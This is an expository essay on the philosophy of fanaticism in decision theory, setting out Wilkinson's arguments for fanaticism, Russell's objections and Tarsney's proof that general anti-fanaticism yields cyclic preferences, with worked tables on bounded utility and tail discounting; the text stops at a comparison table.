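# Tarsney's "Against Anti-Fanaticism" and the costs of ignoring tiny probabilities

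## Fanaticism and Wilkinson's defence of it, 2020 to 2024

One of the oldest problems in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is how much weight to give to a very small probability of something very good or very bad. Fanaticism is the view that an agent should give up any sure good, however great, for a tiny probability of a good enough outcome. The name is pejorative, and until recently few philosophers defended the view for its own sake. The question matters in practice because money that could prevent many cases of malaria could instead be used to make an extreme catastrophe very slightly less likely.

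*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) begins with a case called Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The second funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed as a medium for computation in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research might allow minds to live blissfully forever. The probability that this donation makes the difference is minute, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

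In this debate, an outcome is everything that matters about how the world turns out. Agents choose between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The donor's first prospect has a single outcome, in which one more life is saved. The second almost certainly achieves nothing. A prospect's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. If every life counts equally, the positronium research has the higher expected value however small its chance of success. A donor who maximises expected value will therefore fund the research and let someone die, almost certainly without achieving anything.

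Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism generalises the case using only finite values, so one cannot avoid fanaticism by denying that infinite value is possible. For any probability e above 0, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a prospect giving V with probability e, and 0 otherwise, is better than the certainty of v. Zero is only a point on the scale, and an outcome with value 0 may contain a great many happy lives. The claim therefore covers gambles that risk a flourishing world as well as gambles with nothing to lose.

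Most opponents of fanaticism either put an upper limit on utility, as the economist Kenneth Arrow did, or propose ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough, as d'Alembert and Buffon did in the eighteenth century and Bradley Monton did in 2019. The dispute has continued since Wilkinson's paper appeared in the journal *Ethics*. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) took the sceptical side in the same journal, in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*.

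The intuition that fanaticism is absurd motivates both routes. Wilkinson replies that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition but do not refute it, because someone who misjudges fingerprint evidence can still be right about Dyson's Wager.

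*Saving Fanaticism*, by Kowalczyk, explains the same reluctance more charitably. Suppose a reliable expert reports that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the true probability could be anywhere between 1 and 9 in 400 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25, so the donor has good reason to doubt that the gamble is better than saving one life. On this account, a person can reasonably hesitate over particular fanatical choices even if fanaticism is true.

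### The continuum argument

Fanaticism follows easily from the rule of maximising expected value, but an opponent of fanaticism will reject that rule, so Wilkinson offers four arguments from weaker premises. In these arguments, Wilkinson assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, but holds that similar arguments work on other views.

The first argument goes back to the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead and reaches tiny probabilities in small steps. A prospect that saves 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999, and nobody otherwise, seems better than saving one life for certain, because it offers vastly more lives for a one-in-a-million risk of failure. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again and raising the number of lives enormously seems to give a better prospect still. After about 4.6 million such steps the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 100.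 After about 13.8 million it is below 1 in a million, and the chain can continue down to any probability above zero. If each prospect is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last prospect is better than saving one life for certain, as fanaticism claims.

The steps rest on a principle Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. Under this principle, there is a fixed ratio r below 1 such that, for any prize at any probability, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for multiplying the probability by r. The ratio has to be fixed because otherwise each step could reduce the probability by less than the step before, and the probabilities might run 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on without ever dropping below one half.

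An opponent can deny Minimal Trade-Offs. On this reply, there is a probability threshold, perhaps vague or unknown, and no prize with a probability below it is better than a prize with a probability above it. Wilkinson concedes that the denial has no obvious drawback beyond its clash with intuition. That seems right, because the argument shows that two attractive thoughts conflict, and someone who finds fanaticism incredible already has a reason to reject Minimal Trade-Offs.

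Kowalczyk defends the trade without any chain, at least in rescue cases. A captain can be certain of reaching a small island with one person on it, or can try for a large island with four people and a one-in-three chance of getting there. Suppose first that nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Heading for the small island then gives each of them a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each of them 4/15, so the large island is better for everyone. Finding out who is where doesn't change how many people the captain saves in each state of the sea, so the large island should still be better. The same reasoning works for any probability, provided the large island has enough people on it. An opponent who ignores small probabilities when judging what is best overall must therefore ignore a chance that no one in danger would want the captain to ignore.

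### A dilemma about scale

In his second argument, Wilkinson examines what else an opponent of fanaticism has to believe. He relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when the value of every outcome in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The principle would be wrong for money, because a second million does less for a person than the first. Wilkinson argues that moral value is different, since one more unit of value is by definition always worth one unit. The total view of value also has no privileged unit, so a ranking that changed with the scale would depend on something about outcomes that is not part of the theory of value.

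Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some probability e and some value v, no prize with probability e is better than v for certain. A large enough prize at probability e might still be better than a smaller sure value, say v/1,000. If so, multiplying both the prize and the sure value by 1,000 changes the ranking, because the sure value is now v and no prize at probability e is better than that. This violates Scale Independence.

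The other possibility is that no prize at probability e beats any positive sure value, however small. If we divide the range between e and 1 into tiny equal steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than any positive prize at the higher one. Otherwise the continuum argument would apply again. At that point, a chance of an astronomical number of lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance of an imperceptible benefit, and the difference in probability can be as small as one likes. An agent would need impossibly precise probabilities to know which side of this threshold a choice fell on.

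Fanaticism also has a discontinuity, because raising a probability from zero to almost zero can transform the value of a prospect. Wilkinson answers that the step from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, while the step between two neighbouring probabilities is only one of degree. This is plausible, but anyone who gives up Scale Independence, as defenders of bounded utility do, can still avoid the dilemma.

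### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson considers the remaining two arguments the strongest, and they need one more principle. According to Stochastic Dominance, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket with a 1/3 chance of 2 and a 1/3 chance of 1 dominates a ticket with a 1/2 chance of 1. The first ticket has a 2/3 chance of yielding at least 1, compared with 1/2 for the second, and only the first can yield 2. Few decision theorists reject the principle, and it allows a great deal of risk aversion. By itself it does not settle the choice between a sure thing and a long shot, since the sure thing is more likely to reach a modest level of value but only the long shot can reach a very high one.

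The Egyptology objection comes from population ethics. If the value of the world were the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good to have a child today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. This seems absurd. The objection rests on separability, the idea that parts of the world a choice does not affect should not change how the options rank.

Wilkinson shows that opponents of fanaticism face a version of the same objection. If adding a fixed amount of value to every outcome can change the ranking of two prospects, then the right choice today may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Opponents can avoid this by accepting Background Independence, the principle that such additions never change the ranking. But they still face a problem when the agent is uncertain about the past.

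Suppose the past has an uncertain value, B, which is statistically independent of the present choice and follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with scale 100. This distribution is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and half of its probability lies between -100 and 100. The safe prospect gives 1 for certain. The risky one gives an enormous V with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. An agent who cares about the value of the whole world must compare the two prospects with B added to each.

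The risky prospect is more likely than the safe one to give a total of at least 0. With the safe prospect, B must be at least −1, which has a probability of about 0.503. With the risky prospect, there is a 0.01 chance of winning V, which makes a total of at least 0 almost certain, and a 0.99 chance of winning nothing, in which case B must be at least 0, which has a probability of 0.5. The total probability is therefore about 0.01 + 0.495, or 0.505. Stochastic Dominance requires the risky prospect to do at least as well at every level of value, and the same calculation at a few other levels gives the following figures.

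| Total value to reach | Chance with the risky prospect | Chance with the safe prospect |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.9686 | 0.9683 |
| 0 | 0.5050 | 0.5032 |
| 1 | 0.5018 | 0.5000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0414 | 0.0318 |

This is because the sure gain of 1 makes a difference to reaching a given level only if B falls short of it by no more than 1, which is very unlikely when B spreads over hundreds of units, while the prize V makes a difference when B falls short by almost any amount. Wilkinson gives the general condition that, with a large enough V, the risky prospect is dominant if B has a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least v/e, which here is exactly 100. (One sentence in Wilkinson's paper names the safe option as dominant, but the surrounding argument shows that Wilkinson means the risky one.) If the scale were 1, the safe prospect would have a 0.75 chance of reaching 0 and would not be dominated.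 A normal distribution fails at any width because its lower tail thins out too fast.

So an opponent of fanaticism who accepts Stochastic Dominance must say that the risky prospect is no better than the safe one when the two are compared on their own. They must also say that it becomes strictly better if the agent is uncertain enough about ancient Egypt, even though the choice has no effect on Egypt.

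Wilkinson's last argument, the Indology objection, moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists know less. In his example, years of research could reveal the exact value of everything that happened there. Whatever that value was, it would add the same constant to every outcome, so by Background Independence the risky prospect would be no better than the safe one. The agent knows this before starting, yet Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the risky prospect until the research is complete, even though any possible discovery would overturn that preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

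### Russell's objection and Wilkinson's reply

The Indology objection appeals to a principle of reflection, which says that if one prospect would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is not better now. The Egyptology objection appeals to separability. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) examined Wilkinson's argument and a related one by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and found that reflection and separability, in their general form, both count against fanaticism.

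A lottery over happy lives illustrates the difficulty with separability. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than X and also clearly better than Y. By separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

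Russell makes X and Y depend on the same extra coin toss. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Each lottery still has the probabilities described above, but X and Y together always create the same number of lives as two copies of W, so neither pair can be better than the other. Separability and Stochastic Dominance together imply that one pair is better, at least if a large enough gain in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another. One could keep separability by denying that gains can always make up for losses in this way, and holding that each region of the universe can add only a limited amount of value. In Russell's model of that view, fanaticism is false.

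Reflection fares no better, as Russell (2021) had already shown in a working paper of the same title. If fanaticism is true, some lotteries like W, usually with much steeper prizes, are better than every one of their own possible outcomes. If two such lotteries are run independently and the second is slightly more generous, the second is better by Stochastic Dominance. But once the agent learns which finite prize the second lottery produced, the first, not yet drawn, is better than that prize. So the second lottery is better before its result is known, but worse given any possible result. Defenders of fanaticism therefore have to accept the same pattern that is used against their opponents in the Indology objection.

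Weaker versions of both principles avoid these contradictions and still support fanaticism. Separability limited to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes implies fanaticism, given Stochastic Dominance and the assumption that gains in one place can make up for losses in another. A reflection principle that covers only finitely many possible answers, with Background Independence and some further assumptions, implies fanaticism about gains or its counterpart about losses. Russell suspects that any reason to accept the weak versions is equally a reason to accept the strong ones, and concludes that every remaining consistent position is very strange.

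In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson answers that doubt by limiting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. Russell's contradiction no longer arises, because it requires lotteries tied to the same coin. The Egyptology argument still works, because the value of the past is independent of the present choice. If separability were instead limited to finite prospects, today's choices could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a lottery like W.

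The restriction also has a rationale of its own. Once an agent learns the value of an independent background, the remaining choice is the original one with a constant added to every outcome. Whatever the agent learns, only that constant changes. Wilkinson proposes that if the first prospect is better in each of these shifted comparisons, it is better overall. The proposal does not extend to Russell's two independent lotteries, where each possible result leaves the agent with a different comparison. This rationale largely answers the charge that the restriction is arbitrary.

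It also makes the premise very strong, as Wilkinson acknowledges. For any two prospects with different expected values, some independent background makes the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. Independent separability and Stochastic Dominance together therefore yield nearly all of expected value theory's rankings, for ordinary gambles as well as long shots. Someone who prefers saving 100 lives for certain to a fair coin toss for saving 201 must already reject one of the two principles, almost certainly separability, so the Egyptology argument gives that person no separate reason to accept fanaticism.

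## Tarsney's 2023 proof that general anti-fanaticism leads in a circle

The debate over Wilkinson's arguments concerns whether fanaticism is true. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) asked whether anyone can consistently hold the opposite view. The paper first appeared as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and later in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. It contains a short proof that a sufficiently general form of anti-fanaticism leads to circular preferences. The proof does not assume separability or anything about how much risk an agent should accept.

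### Anti-fanaticism as a requirement of its own

Tarsney treats fanaticism and anti-fanaticism as claims about what rationality requires. Fanaticism requires an agent to take a long shot if the prize is good enough, while anti-fanaticism sometimes requires the agent to refuse, however good the prize. A person can reject both by holding that rationality requires neither preference, a position Tarsney calls permissivism. An argument against either view is therefore not automatically an argument for the other.

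This gap is easy to miss. For example, Barrett defends a "moderate" decision theory in *In Defence of Moderation* that rejects fanaticism, and so denies that funding speculative research with a tiny chance of success is better than a sure benefit. Someone who denies this could think that the sure benefit is better, or that neither option is better than the other.

The narrow version of anti-fanaticism covers choices between a sure outcome and a long shot, the kind Wilkinson discusses. On this view, there is some good outcome, some worse outcome and some probability p above 0 such that a rational agent must prefer the good outcome for certain to a gamble that gives any prize, however great, with probability p or less and the worse outcome otherwise. Most people find this intuitive. Few would trade 100 years of happy life for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise.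 The matching claim about losses is that a rational agent must sometimes run a tiny risk of an astronomically bad outcome instead of accepting a moderately bad one for certain.

### Small shifts in middling probabilities

Real decisions rarely look like this. A voter's preferred candidate has some middling chance of winning without that one vote, and the vote raises it very slightly. Similarly, when a donor pays for work on preventing human extinction, humanity already has some chance of surviving without the donation, which might make that chance a little higher.

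Tarsney compares two choices to show that this makes no difference to the intuition. Let e be a very small number. In the first choice, the agent can take a certain gain of 1 or a 2e chance of gaining 1/e.

| | State with probability 1 − 2e | State with probability 2e |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1/e |

In the second choice, the agent already has a 0.5 − e chance of the large gain and can either add 1 to every outcome or raise that chance to 0.5 + e.

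| | State with probability 0.5 − e | State with probability 0.5 + e |
|---|---|---|
| Sure improvement | 1 + 1/e | 1 |
| Probability shift | 0 | 1/e |

If e is 0.001, the first choice is between 1 for certain and a 1 in 500 chance of 1,000. In the second, the chance of the large gain is 49.9 per cent with the sure improvement and 50.1 per cent without it. The riskier option's expected value is higher by 1 in both tables. Neither state in the second table has a small probability, and only the difference between their probabilities is small. But anyone who finds it absurd to give up the sure gain in the first choice will probably find it just as absurd in the second.

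*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this with a different example. A Pascal's mugging is a demand for a real sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. In the post, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to hell, and a stranger offers to prevent this in exchange for a wallet. The stranger argues that the offer can't be a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50 per cent. That probability is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the chance that doing so would save anyone is still tiny.

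The post treats the chance of making a difference as what matters. Tarsney thinks people describe voting in terms of "very small probabilities" because they focus on the difference they make, when they ought to care about how well things turn out. He also notes that extinction is more complicated, because if history is sensitive enough to small changes, any choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. On either description, an anti-fanatic who wants to resist expected value reasoning about voting or extinction needs a view that covers uncertain baselines.

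### The general version

Suppose an agent's baseline prospect gives an outcome G with probability q and a worse outcome B otherwise. An improvement, written I, is a rule that turns each outcome into a strictly better one, if a better one exists. The change can differ between outcomes. For someone who stays home on election day, an hour of television is an improvement because it makes the evening slightly better whoever wins. Tarsney treats improvements as certain. Real ones never quite are, but this simplification seems harmless.

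General Positive Anti-Fanaticism is the claim that rationality requires preferences of the following kind:

*There is some improvement I and some probability p > 0 such that, for all outcomes G and B with G better than B, every baseline probability q < 1, and every p′ with 0 < p′ ≤ p and q + p′ ≤ 1,*

*(I(G) with probability q, I(B) otherwise) ≻ (G with probability q + p′, B otherwise).*

The symbol ≻ means the agent strictly prefers the option on the left. In words, a large enough sure improvement is always preferable to a small enough probability shift.

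The agent can make the improvement as large and the threshold p as small as they like, but they must choose both first. If they choose saving a thousand lives and a threshold of one in a billion, that same pair must work for every G, every B and every baseline probability. Setting q to 0 gives the narrow version, since the agent then compares I(B) for certain with a tiny chance of G.

General Negative Anti-Fanaticism is the corresponding principle for bad outcomes. It requires that there be some sure worsening so large, and some probability so small, that the agent always prefers raising the chance of a terrible outcome by that probability to accepting the worsening. General Anti-Fanaticism combines the two principles.

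### Four premises and a table

Tarsney's proof uses these principles:

- Acyclicity: strict preferences never run in a circle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on down to Z, the agent does not prefer Z to A.
- Minimal Dominance: if one outcome is better than another, a rational agent prefers the certainty of the better one to the certainty of the worse one.
- No Best Outcome: for every outcome, there is a strictly better one.
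- No Worst Outcome: for every outcome, there is a strictly worse one.

Theorem 1 shows that Acyclicity, Minimal Dominance and No Best Outcome together rule out General Positive Anti-Fanaticism. If No Worst Outcome replaces No Best Outcome, the three principles rule out the negative version.

A small example shows how the whole proof works. Suppose there are four equally likely states, an anti-fanatic's threshold is 1/4, and the improvement adds 1 to every outcome. This threshold is unrealistically high, but it keeps the table short.

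| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds 1 in every state and then subtracts 5 in one state. The anti-fanatic must prefer each prospect to the one above it. For example, the anti-fanatic must prefer P2 to P1, which gives 6 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. Starting from a baseline with an even chance of 6 or 1, shifting a probability of 1/4 from the 1 to the 6 gives P1, and adding 1 to both outcomes gives P2. The anti-fanatic must prefer adding 1 because the shift in probability is no bigger than the threshold.

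The same holds for the other steps, with a different baseline each time. In the step from P0 to P1, the baseline is a 3/4 chance of 5 and a 1/4 chance of 0, and the shift would make the 5 certain. In the step from P3 to P4, the baseline is 3 for certain, so the agent compares 4 for certain with a 1/4 chance of 8 and a 3/4 chance of 3.

The anti-fanatic therefore prefers P1 to P0, P2 to P1, P3 to P2 and P4 to P3. But P0 gives 5 for certain and P4 gives 4 for certain, so by Minimal Dominance the anti-fanatic also prefers P0 to P4. These preferences form a circle, which Acyclicity forbids. Changing the sign of every number in the table produces the corresponding circle for losses, in the opposite direction.

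A smaller threshold only makes the table longer. For any p, choose a whole number n large enough that 1/n is no greater than p, and take n equally likely states. Start from any outcome o, and write Iᵏ(o) for the result of improving it k times. P0 gives Iⁿ⁺¹(o) in every state. Each of the n steps adds one improvement everywhere and removes n + 1 improvements from one state, and at the end Pₙ gives Iⁿ(o) in every state. The agent has preferred every step and has one improvement fewer than at the start. (The thesis applies to shifts of p or less, which is why 1/n need not equal p exactly. If it applied only to shifts of exactly p, the proof would need a slightly stronger dominance principle.)

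The numbers in the example are only labels. The proof requires five improvements to be better than four, but not by any particular amount, so it works even if each improvement adds far less than the one before. Nobody can avoid the proof's conclusion just by denying that value can be measured on a scale, or that the value of the world is a sum of the value of lives.

### The price of giving up a premise

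No Best Outcome guarantees that every improvement in the table is a real one. If there were a best outcome, repeated improvements might reach it, and P0 and Pₙ could then be the same. The principle can hold even if value is limited, since in a series of outcomes with values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each is better than the last but none exceeds 1. Tarsney notes that an extreme negative utilitarian, who thinks that only suffering matters and that happiness does not even break ties, might reject the principle and regard an empty world as the best possible outcome. So might Leibniz, who held that the actual world is the best of all possible worlds. Few opponents of fanaticism would want to rely on either view.

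Minimal Dominance is even harder to deny, and Tarsney knows of no one who rejects it. It is much weaker than Stochastic Dominance, which Wilkinson relied on, because it only compares outcomes that are certain. It doesn't imply that an even chance of 6 or 7 is preferable to 5 for certain. It also doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter morally, because the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent broke a promise or harmed someone to bring it about.

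That leaves Acyclicity. The usual argument for it is the money pump, in which a trader charges an agent a small fee for each swap to something the agent prefers, until the agent is back at the start and poorer. Tarsney concedes that this threat is weaker than usual here, because an anti-fanatic who ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any circle of preferences shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. At one swap per second, a trader would need more than 30 million years to complete the circle.

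Still, an agent's preferences are not reasonable just because the agent is hard to exploit. Someone offered all the prospects in the table at once would strictly prefer another to whichever one they picked, whether there were five of them or 10¹⁵. Tarsney does not entirely dismiss accepting circular preferences, but regards it as a very serious drawback and concludes that one should reject General Anti-Fanaticism.

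The proof resembles an argument that Derek Parfit made in 2003 against views on which small benefits to different people should not be added up. On such a view, giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of people an extra minute. Suppose a population is somewhat larger than 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, and for each person there is a choice between giving that person a year and giving everyone a minute. Choosing the year every time gives each person one extra year, but everyone would have been better off if the minute had been chosen every time, because each person would have gained more than a year.

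Tarsney's table replaces people with states of the world, and the mistake is reversed. Parfit's opponent repeatedly chooses a large benefit to one person over small benefits that would have added up to more, whereas the anti-fanatic repeatedly chooses a small gain in every state even though the large losses add up to more.

Parfit's opponents can also avoid his conclusion in a way the anti-fanatic cannot. They can choose different examples and say, perhaps, that no number of licks of a lollipop adds up to a close friendship. The anti-fanatic would have to say that no number of small probability shifts adds up to the difference between one certain outcome and another, but shifts of any fixed size above zero add up to 1 if there are enough of them.

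### One threshold for every baseline

A more promising reply is to question the thesis that the proof refutes. The cases that motivate the general version, voting and extinction, have intermediate baseline probabilities, but the thesis requires the same threshold to apply however close the baseline is to certainty.

This matters most in the step from P0 to P1, where the agent trades a certain 5 for a 3/4 chance of 6 and a 1/4 chance of 1. With a threshold of one in a billion, the agent would give up a secure and extremely good outcome for one further improvement and a one in a billion risk of losing almost everything. People accept tiny risks of disaster for small gains, as when they drive across town for a better meal. But a dislike of long shots does not obviously commit anyone to accepting such risks at every scale, and a cautious person might well refuse this one.

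The contradiction disappears if the threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose that an agent ranks prospects by expected utility, and that an outcome with value v has utility 1 − 2⁻ᵛ, so each extra unit of value halves the outcome's distance from a ceiling of 1. Adding 1 to the value of every outcome then halves the expected distance from the ceiling. Shifting probability p′ from B to G reduces the expected distance by less than p′ times B's distance. If p′ is at most (1 − q)/2, that reduction is less than half of the expected distance, however good G is and however bad B is, so the agent prefers the sure improvement.

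In the example, this agent's expected utilities are about 0.969 for P0, 0.863 for P1, 0.871 for P2, 0.905 for P3 and 0.938 for P4. The agent refuses the step from P0 to P1 but accepts the other three, so its preferences don't form a circle. It is still strongly anti-fanatical: when the chance of a good future is even, it would choose the sure improvement over any shift of up to 25 percentage points in that chance.

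But the threshold shrinks toward zero as the baseline approaches certainty. If a good future is already 99.9999 per cent likely, the threshold is one in two million, and the agent may give up the improvement to remove the last one in a million chance of disaster. Many real catastrophes are already unlikely, and an anti-fanatic may want to resist expected value reasoning about them too. So the reply keeps the intuition about middling probabilities but gives up the intuition about very unlikely disasters. Whether that is acceptable depends on how firmly one holds the second intuition, and the examples of voting and extinction at middling odds give little reason to hold it firmly.

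### From the same table to a weak fanaticism

Tarsney also considers whether the table supports fanaticism. It does if one replaces Acyclicity with two stronger premises, Completeness and Transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or likes them equally. Transitivity is the principle from the continuum argument, applied here to liking one prospect at least as much as another.

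Suppose such an agent liked each prospect in the table at least as much as the one above it. By Transitivity, the agent would like P4 at least as much as P0, which contradicts Minimal Dominance. So at some step the agent doesn't like the lower prospect at least as much as the upper one, and by Completeness must strictly prefer the upper one. At that step, the agent prefers a small probability shift to a sure improvement. Since such a table exists for any improvement and any threshold, there is always some case in which the agent prefers a shift no larger than the threshold to the sure improvement. This is Theorem 2, and Tarsney calls its conclusion Weakly General Fanaticism. The negative version follows in the same way from No Worst Outcome.

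Tarsney does not think this is a strong argument for fanaticism. He accepts Transitivity but is inclined to reject Completeness, since a rational agent might have no preference between some pairs of prospects. The conclusion is also very weak. Unlike fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense, it guarantees the preference only for some baseline, some pair of outcomes and some small shift. In the example, an agent can satisfy it just by preferring 5 for certain to a 3/4 chance of 6 and a 1/4 chance of 1, which nobody would call fanatical.

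No argument from the same premises could establish narrow fanaticism, because an agent can satisfy all of them and still refuse some long shots, however large the prize. One example is an agent whose utility scale has limits that no outcome reaches.

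## Four ways of avoiding fanaticism, tested against the proof

The two traditional ways of avoiding fanaticism are limiting utility and ignoring small probabilities. Both work in a simple choice between a sure gain and a long shot. But Tarsney proves that neither can always favour a sure improvement over a small shift in probability without giving up one of his premises. In their usual forms, they fail at different baseline probabilities.

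### A ceiling on utility

In expected utility theory, the agent gives each outcome a utility, which need not be proportional to its value, and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. Utility is bounded if it has an upper and a lower limit. The usual reason for requiring bounds is the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing lottery whose prize doubles with every toss, like Russell's lottery W. If utility has no upper limit, some lottery of this kind has infinite expected utility even though every prize is finite. In 1977 the economist Robert Aumann also favored bounds because they avoid fanaticism, which he found about as hard to accept as infinite utility.

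Suppose an outcome with value x has utility x/(x + 1), so that a value of 1 has utility 0.5, a value of 9,999 has utility 0.9999, and utility never reaches 1. The agent can either add 1 to the value of every outcome or shift a probability of 0.001 from an outcome worth 0 to one worth 9,999. The expected utility of each option depends on how likely the outcome worth 9,999 already is.

| Initial chance of the good outcome | Sure gain of 1 | Shift of 0.001 |
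|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.7500 | 0.5009 |
| 0.999 | 0.9994 | 0.9999 |

The sure gain wins easily in the first two rows and loses in the third. When the good outcome has a probability of 0.999, the extra 1 will almost certainly go to a world already worth 9,999, where it adds about a hundred-millionth of a unit of utility. It adds 0.5 in the remaining 1 in 1,000 case, so its expected contribution is about 0.0005. The shift turns that bad case into one close to the utility ceiling, so its expected contribution is about 0.001.

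Tarsney gives the general condition. Let U be the ceiling, B the bad outcome, I(B) the improved version of B, q the initial chance of the good outcome and p the size of the shift. If the good outcome is close enough to the ceiling, the shift wins whenever

*q > 1 − p × (U − u(B)) / (u(I(B)) − u(B)).*

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.001 × 1/0.5, or 0.998. A bigger improvement moves this point closer to certainty but cannot remove it, because the fraction is always greater than 1. When the good outcome has a probability of 0.999, for instance, a sure gain of 1,000 is better than the shift to an outcome worth 9,999 but worse than the same shift to an outcome worth a billion.

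Beckstead and Thomas noticed a related oddity. In the third row, the agent would rather add 1 to the bad outcome, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, than add 1 to the good outcome, which has a 999 in 1,000 chance.

An agent can avoid all this by making utility completely flat above some level. Perhaps every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives has the maximum utility. There is then an improvement large enough to lift any outcome to the maximum, and no probability shift can beat it. (It can still tie, if the shift also makes the maximum certain, so the anti-fanatic has to settle for a slightly weaker thesis.)

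With an improvement this large, every outcome in the table used for the proof has the maximum utility, because each one contains at least one improvement. The agent is therefore indifferent between all the prospects, including P0 and Pₙ, although P0 is certain to turn out better, which violates Minimal Dominance. The alternative is to say that nothing is really better than the outcomes with maximum utility, which denies No Best Outcome. Tarsney objects that whether saving another life makes the world better should not depend on what is convenient for decision theory.

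### Ignoring small probabilities

The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and Monton calls it Nicolausian discounting. In the simplest versions, an agent ignores every outcome, or every state of the world, whose probability falls below a set threshold.

Pruss (2022) describes a game that poses a problem for ignoring every result whose probability is below a fixed threshold. A player receives K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to some huge N. The game is clearly worth playing, since only one result loses money, but if N is large enough, every result falls below the threshold and none is left to evaluate. An alternative rule ignores the least likely results only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but it does not settle which results to ignore in this game, because all of them are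 equally likely.

Another refinement is to ignore outcomes that are at least, say, a million times less likely than the most likely one. Suppose that a ticket pays nothing if a coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, pays a random amount between $10 and $11, in steps of a millionth of a cent. A rival ticket pays nothing on heads and $9 on tails. Each of the first ticket's hundred million possible prizes is unlikely enough to be ignored, so the agent chooses the rival, which pays less on tails and the same on heads. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties doesn't help, because the two tickets are not tied. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes the same point about tie-breaking, and adds that versions which ignore unlikely states either produce cycles or violate dominance in other ways.

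Tail discounting is more promising. The agent ranks a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small part at each end, perhaps 0.01 per cent, and then maximises expected value. One way to ignore the tails is to treat anything above the 99.99th percentile as no better than the outcome at that percentile, and anything below the 0.01st as no worse than the outcome there. Splitting one prize into a hundred million slightly different ones now makes almost no difference, and the ignored tails can be used to break ties in a way that respects Stochastic Dominance.

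An agent who follows this rule turns down an ordinary long shot. Offered 1 for certain or a 1 in 50,000 chance of 100,000, the agent ignores the prize and takes the 1. But suppose the chance of the 100,000 is already 49.999 per cent, and the choice is between adding 1 to every outcome and raising that chance to 50.001 per cent. Ignoring the tails doesn't affect this comparison. The expected values are 50,000 with the sure gain and 50,001 with the higher chance, so the agent chooses the higher chance, just as someone who ignored nothing would. The agent also agrees with that person about reducing the risk of extinction from 0.5 to 0.5 − e, however small e is.

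The five prospects from the proof show how this differs from bounded utility. The table below gives each prospect's expected utility on the x/(x + 1) scale and its average value when the agent ignores the best and worst quarters.

| Prospect | Outcomes in the four states | Expected bounded utility | Average without the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.833 | 5 |
| P1 | 1, 6, 6, 6 | 0.768 | 6 |
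| P2 | 2, 2, 7, 7 | 0.771 | 4.5 |
| P3 | 3, 3, 3, 8 | 0.785 | 3 |
| P4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.800 | 4 |

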